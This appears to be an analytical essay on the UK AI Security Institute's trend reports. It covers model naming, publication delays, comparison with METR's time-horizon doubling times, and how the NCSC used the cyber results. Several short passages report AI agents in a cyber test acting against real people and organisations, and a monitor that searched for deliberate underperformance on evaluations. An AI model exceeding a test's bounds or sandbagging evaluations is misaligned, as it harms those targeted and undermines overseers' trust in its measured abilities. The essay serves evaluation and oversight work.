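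One advantage of naming models is that their developers can answer in public. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekanın aldatma yetenekleri güvenlik testlerinde yeni bir seviyeye ulaştı* reports that AISI identified models from Anthropic and OpenAI after AI agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. Anthropic replied that AISI had switched off the normal layers of protection, and OpenAI said that the test did not represent everyday use. Both points are fair, and readers need them to interpret the results. AISI can answer most such objections in advance by stating next to each result which safeguards were off.

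The strongest reason for caution is that a company that dislikes its results can refuse to provide its next model. There is little evidence that this has happened. Anthropic left AISI out of its tests of Mythos 5.1 about four weeks after the incident report, but ITPro's account suggests that this was not aimed at AISI alone. OpenAI, which AISI had also named, still gave it early access to GPT-6 Astra. A company might not admit that bad publicity was its reason, so this is only weak evidence that companies don't withhold models over it.

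Withholding model names may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it did not guarantee AISI access. In May 2024, when AISI was using colour names instead, the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote, citing press reports, that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it had requested before releasing their latest models. AISI has not shown that it gets more models by withholding names.

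### What a delay costs

AISI's publication delays have varied a lot:

| Finding | When AISI had it | When AISI published it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber horizons double every eight months | November 2025 | 18 December 2025 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Cyber horizons double every 4.7 months | February 2026 | by 14 May 2026 | about 3 months |
| Agents acted outside a cyber test | 28 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 1 week |

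The third row shows that the AI Security Institute (AISI) can publish quickly even when the matter is embarrassing and involves outside organisations. It released a full technical report on the incident together with its announcement. A trend estimate is less urgent and may need more checking, but the difference in speed is still large.

A three-month delay can cause a planning error much longer than three months. Suppose a security agency had wanted to know, in March 2026, when models would reliably handle cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. From Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 to eight hours is 4.9 doublings:

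- At eight months each, that is 39 months, or December 2028.
- At 4.7 months each, it is 23 months, or August 2027.

An agency that relied on the published figure would have expected to have 16 more months than AISI's own latest estimate implied. Even that faster estimate was too slow, and newer models had already exceeded the trend by the time it first became public.

AISI did not explain the delay. Waiting allowed it to check the February estimate and put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in context. It may also have been unwilling to publish a figure that depended on unreleased models. But a doubling time reveals almost nothing about any one model and gives an attacker nothing to use. AISI probably has less reason to withhold an overall rate of progress than anything else it withholds. It could have published the estimate in February and labelled it provisional.

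An old figure can keep circulating after a new one is published. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) covered the 4.7-month estimate on 14 May, but in late June Anadolu Agency still wrote that some cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every eight months. The delay may have contributed, since it gave the old figure an extra three months to spread. But AISI had also put the eight-month estimate in its best-known report and the correction in a blog post. In December 2026, its web pages still linked to the Trends Report at the top. A dated note beside the old estimate would have been an easy way to warn readers.

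### Alternatives to full secrecy

AISI could use code names at first and publish the real names later. A reasonable rule would be to reveal each model's name a year after its release, or sooner if the developer has fixed the weakness. The two models in the Trends Report's safeguards comparison came out in 2024 or 2025, so under this rule AISI could have named both by the end of 2026. Waiting for a fix is pointless for open-weight models, because a developer cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded.

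The rule should apply to all developers equally. If AISI named models only with the developer's consent, companies with good results would agree first. Readers would then suspect that the others had done badly, so the best of those would have a reason to agree too. In the end only the company with the worst result would gain from refusing, and readers could probably work out which one it was. A fixed date avoids this and means AISI doesn't have to negotiate over each result.

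AISI could let approved researchers use its own computers to work with data it cannot publish. Statistical offices do something similar with confidential business data, and check that the results researchers take away do not identify anyone. Researchers would need each model's attempts and each task's length and difficulty, but not the text of the tasks. They could then refit the curve, leaving out any model or developer they chose. The weakness is that AISI would choose who got access, so it should publish its reasons whenever it turned someone down.

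An outside audit would require fewer people to see the data. In 2026 the non-profits METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices and had access to internal code and documents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The two groups could not independently disclose what the company removed.

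AISI could invite auditors to check whether the published trend follows from its records, count the models it tested but left out, and state how much it had asked them to remove from their report. In May 2024 AISI said it was building an external panel to review its publications. To judge such a review, readers would need to know who took part and whether the panel saw the underlying data or only a draft.

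Many statistical offices apply a stricter test of anonymity. They will not publish a total if very few firms contribute to it or if one firm accounts for most of it, because readers could work out an individual firm's figure. By this standard AISI could not publish a best-so-far line, since each step is a single model's score. AISI describes the Trends Report's results as aggregated, but this line is closer to a list of individual scores with the names removed. AISI should therefore either name the leading models or accept that well-informed readers will identify some of them.

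Statistical offices also commonly announce publication dates in advance and explain their revisions. AISI could publish its doubling time on a fixed date every quarter, using only models public by a set cut-off, and show the previous estimates beside the new one. If it had published on the last day of March 2026, readers would have had the February estimate about six weeks earlier. A fixed date would also make it harder for ministers or companies to delay an inconvenient result without anyone noticing.

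## Comparing the government series with public benchmarks

The public can follow AI progress without relying on a government institute, through METR's time horizons for software, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and the Artificial Analysis rankings. They can also follow individual benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software.

How much the public learns from AISI's series depends on what it adds to public benchmarks. The table covers the main claims of the Trends Report.

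| Claim | Closest public source | What AISI added |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber time horizons double every eight months | METR's horizons for software | A separate measure for cyber, based on private tasks |
| Models complete over 40% of software tasks that take an hour or more | METR's horizons | Very little |
| Models beat PhD-level experts in biology and chemistry | Public science benchmarks | Questions about laboratory work, and some checks in a laboratory |
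| Self-replication scores rose from under 5% to over 60% | RepliBench, AISI's own published benchmark | Results for models from different years |
| One model took 40 times as long to jailbreak as another | Public attack competitions | Attacks by experts, with developers' cooperation |
| Better scaffolds raise scores | SWE-bench results | An experiment on private cyber tasks |
| Open models trail closed ones by four to eight months | Artificial Analysis and METR | A calculation from their data |

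The software result added least, because METR had released its first time horizons in March 2025, nine months before the Trends Report. The biology result was partly new. The release for the International AI Safety Report (2026) says that leading systems did better than PhD-level experts on science benchmarks in 2025, so that much was available elsewhere. But AISI directly tested whether models can troubleshoot a failed experiment, and a high score on a general science benchmark is weak evidence of that ability.

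AISI also relied on public data in less obvious places. It cited METR for the claim that time horizons are growing in other fields, such as mathematics and competitive programming. When it examined whether larger models are more persuasive, it used Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for the closed models because the true figures were unknown, apparently even to AISI, despite its access to models.

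Some of the report required no special access. For example, AISI ran a survey of nearly 2,500 UK voters that a university or polling company could also have run, and found that 32% of chatbot users had used AI for election research in the week before the 2024 general election.

### Do the doubling times agree?

AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber is best compared with the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software results, because both are for 80% reliability since late 2024.

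METR's best-known figures are for 50% reliability and cover a longer period. Its original dataset showed horizons doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). News reports can confuse this period with a more recent one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story from MIT Technology Review, says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but that figure probably describes only recent models.

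| Skill and source | Period | Reliability | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, AISI's first estimate | Early 2023 to mid-2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months |
| Software, METR | 2019 to 2025 | 50% | about 7 months |
| Cyber, AISI's second estimate | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months |
| Software, AISI's calculation from METR's data | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months |

Assuming that cyber skills grow at METR's rate for software would have produced an error of little more than a tenth in either comparison. That gap is too small to mean much given the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Over 14 months, doubling times of 4.7 and 4.2 months produce horizons that differ by 28%, but the upper end of METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 alone was 2.3 times the central estimate.

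AISI presents METR's results as independent support, and there is a good case for this. The two organisations used different tasks and measured different skills. AISI keeps its tasks private, so models are unlikely to have memorised the answers. METR acknowledges that its trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks it includes, but if the fast growth were an accident of that choice, AISI's tasks would probably not show such a similar rate.

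But the estimates have a lot in common. AISI took its method from METR and tested a "slightly different" selection of models, so most of the models are probably the same. The skills overlap too, since some of METR's tasks are on cyber. Both series also rely mostly on experts' estimates of how long the longest tasks take humans. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and AISI had few measured times for its six. Errors in these estimates could therefore distort both doubling times in the same direction.

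The value of a second estimate depends on how closely its errors are related to those of the first. If two estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

error of the average ÷ error of one estimate = √((1 + ρ) ÷ 2)

Averaging the two estimates reduces the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Nobody has measured the correlation between AISI's errors and METR's, but it is probably well above zero because the two estimates share a method and models.

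Both series could also be wrong about real work in the same way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark. He cites internal OpenAI data in which the time horizon for real research work at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. AISI's narrow cyber tasks are also self-contained, so its agreement with METR does not answer this objection. The agreement is good evidence that rapid growth is not limited to one organisation's tasks, but weak evidence about how fast AI is improving at real jobs.

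### Where the two series differ

AISI's separate cyber measure was most useful when Claude Mythos Preview came out. Adding that model to METR's data shortened the software doubling time only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4. If METR had eight earlier frontier models, evenly spaced over 16 months, and Mythos Preview came three months after the last of them, a change that small would mean the model's software horizon was only about a third longer than the earlier trend predicted.

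The same model was so far above the trend in AISI's cyber tests that the jump in cyber was probably much larger than the jump in software. Readers who followed only METR's trend would have missed the larger jump in cyber. However, METR's estimate may be too low because there were too few long tasks, so the real difference could be smaller.

In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on skills relevant to AI research, which AISI's cyber series does not cover. They warned that these skills are getting harder to measure. The new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones.

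Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that required judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. A series built only from tasks with a clear right answer would not show this weakness, however many models it covered.

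### What special access adds

AISI switched off the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, which public testers cannot do with a closed model. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI's results support OpenAI's assessment that both models had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. An outside check is valuable because a company has reasons to rate its own model high, to advertise its power, and reasons to rate it low, to help avoid restrictions.

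Early access benefits the government more than the public. Ministers and security agencies can learn of a jump in ability before a model launches, but AISI published its results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.2 Astra only after the developers had announced the models.

Unreleased models can still change how fast the frontier appears to move. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four of the non-profit's researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

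One analysis found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores came from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. METR's evidence included several unreleased models.

The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could still be read as showing steady progress with one jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule out this reading. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) The finding covers only one company, and METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. It still shows that a series limited to released models can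 miss a change in the pace of progress.

It also shows that organizations outside government can get special access. Mother Jones points out that METR's access depends on company policy, but companies also give AISI access voluntarily. METR's access came with limits on what it could publish, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. However, METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. AISI's Trends Report has only a general notice that AISI withheld information about its methods for high-risk tasks. AISI could adopt METR's practice without revealing the tasks.

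AISI has a clearer advantage in comparing safeguards across companies. A developer can test its own protections, but it has little reason to give a competitor a version of its model to attack. AISI works with several developers and can use the same team of attackers on each model. The public learned from this testing that some recent models were far better protected than others, but did not learn which models they were.

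AISI also used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its own test runs for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. The monitor found no model that reasoned openly about doing so. Outside groups had looked for the same behaviour in other tests and not found it, so AISI's result mainly added to the number of tests checked. None of these searches could rule out a model that underperformed without writing down its intention.

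### Errors in public and private tests

In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a set of SWE-bench problems that people had checked for quality. It found faulty tests and contamination, meaning that models had seen some of the problems in training. Because the benchmark is public, outsiders could examine the affected problems and decide whether they agreed.

Contamination inflates models' scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. The table shows how the same model would score with a simple scaffold and with a better one if faulty tests made 15% of the problems impossible to pass.

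| | Problems truly solved at first | Measured score | Problems truly solved later | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 70% | 60% | 99% | 84% |
| Better scaffold | 95% | 81% | 100% | 85% |

The two agents' scores converge at about 85%, the highest score possible on this benchmark. A reader who assumes the maximum is 100% could wrongly conclude that better scaffolds stopped helping while there was still plenty of room for improvement.

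AISI's Trends Report names saturation as a possible reason why better scaffolds had lost some of their advantage on SWE-bench. The report does not specify which version of SWE-bench AISI used, but if it was SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's audit makes saturation a more likely explanation.

Outsiders cannot check AISI's private tasks in this way. They also cannot reanalyse its narrow cyber results the way Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's, because AISI has not published each model's result on each task.

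Readers therefore depend on AISI to find and admit its own mistakes. It has done so at least twice in 2026, with the cyber test it had accidentally made impossible and with the faulty network in Zero Energy. Help Net Security reports that a router fault let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the range, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI also disclosed that it had turned off a set of Windows protections that did not work well in its simulation, and that the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward. A defender can use these details to judge how closely the range resembles a real network.

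If a model solves a task without cheating, the task must be possible. Mythos Preview's perfect scores on AISI's six longest cyber tasks are therefore good evidence that all six can be solved. An accidental shortcut is harder to notice than an impossible task, because a model that uses the shortcut appears to have improved.

AISI could reduce both risks by running each new model on public and private tasks of the same kind. If public scores rose much faster than private ones, contamination would be a likely cause. If only private scores jumped, AISI would have reason to check its tasks for shortcuts. Publishing both scores would let readers compare them without seeing the private tasks.

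### How the security agencies used the results

AISI says it tracks cyber progress to inform how governments prepare, and works with organisations such as the NCSC, which advises businesses. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a post written with the NCSC on how defenders can use AI to strengthen systems, detect threats and automate their response to attacks.

The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a warning by Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer. Help Net Security reports that Haigh advised organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. That advice fits AISI's trend, in which time horizons grow almost sixfold in a year.

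Haigh also said the test did not show that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine, he also thought the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones.

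This judgment goes beyond AISI's test because it also depends on the NCSC's knowledge of the security of British companies, which METR and Epoch AI do not have. The NCSC connected a test score with the networks that people use, which a benchmark cannot do by itself.

The warning also used AISI's work on open-weight models. Haigh cited a lag of four to six months and concluded that models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's would probably become openly available during 2027. AISI's own range was slightly wider but also pointed to 2027, so the NCSC could give sound advice without a precise estimate.

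Haigh acknowledged that the advice was not new. He said that the necessary tools and standards already existed, but that organisations now needed to use them more urgently. An organisation that already followed the guidance would have had little to change apart from working faster. AISI's results gave the NCSC a reason to repeat its advice more forcefully.

### Does official standing make a difference?

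Some evidence suggests that AISI's results reach people who can act on them. TRT Haber reports that the Prime Minister received the Zero Energy findings before he said, on 30 November, that it was time to draw a clear line to keep humans in control of AI. The findings may have influenced him, but so may the large AI-assisted cyberattack that had disrupted benefits services the week before, or King Charles's decision to call a summit on AI safety for that Friday.

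International use of AISI's figures is harder to find. The release for the International AI Safety Report includes progress on software tasks and in a cybersecurity competition among its highlights, but no trend figure from AISI. The full report may still use AISI's figures. Even heavy use would be weak evidence of their reputation abroad, because the UK government commissioned the report and AISI houses its secretariat. However, independent experts wrote the report, so this link does not mean that AISI controlled its conclusions.

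Other governments do not always use AISI as a source. NCSC New Zealand's *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* describes how Mythos Preview can find unknown software flaws and turn them into working exploits, and cites Anthropic. AISI's tests would have been a more independent source on the model's cyber skills, though they did not measure exactly the same thing.

Private testers can be just as influential without official standing. Mother Jones called METR's study of Anthropic the most influential new evidence behind the growing alarm in the AI safety community, although Anthropic had redacted much of the study. That community already follows METR closely, whereas a company's security manager may pay more attention to a warning from the national cyber agency, though none of the evidence tests this.

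By early December it was too soon to tell whether organisations had acted on the NCSC's warning. Even if many later reviewed their risk analyses, it would still be hard to tell how much AISI's results had influenced them and how much the recent attacks had. Researchers could get better evidence by showing the same test result to two randomly chosen groups of security managers, telling one group that it came from AISI and the other that it came from METR, and comparing what each group planned to do.
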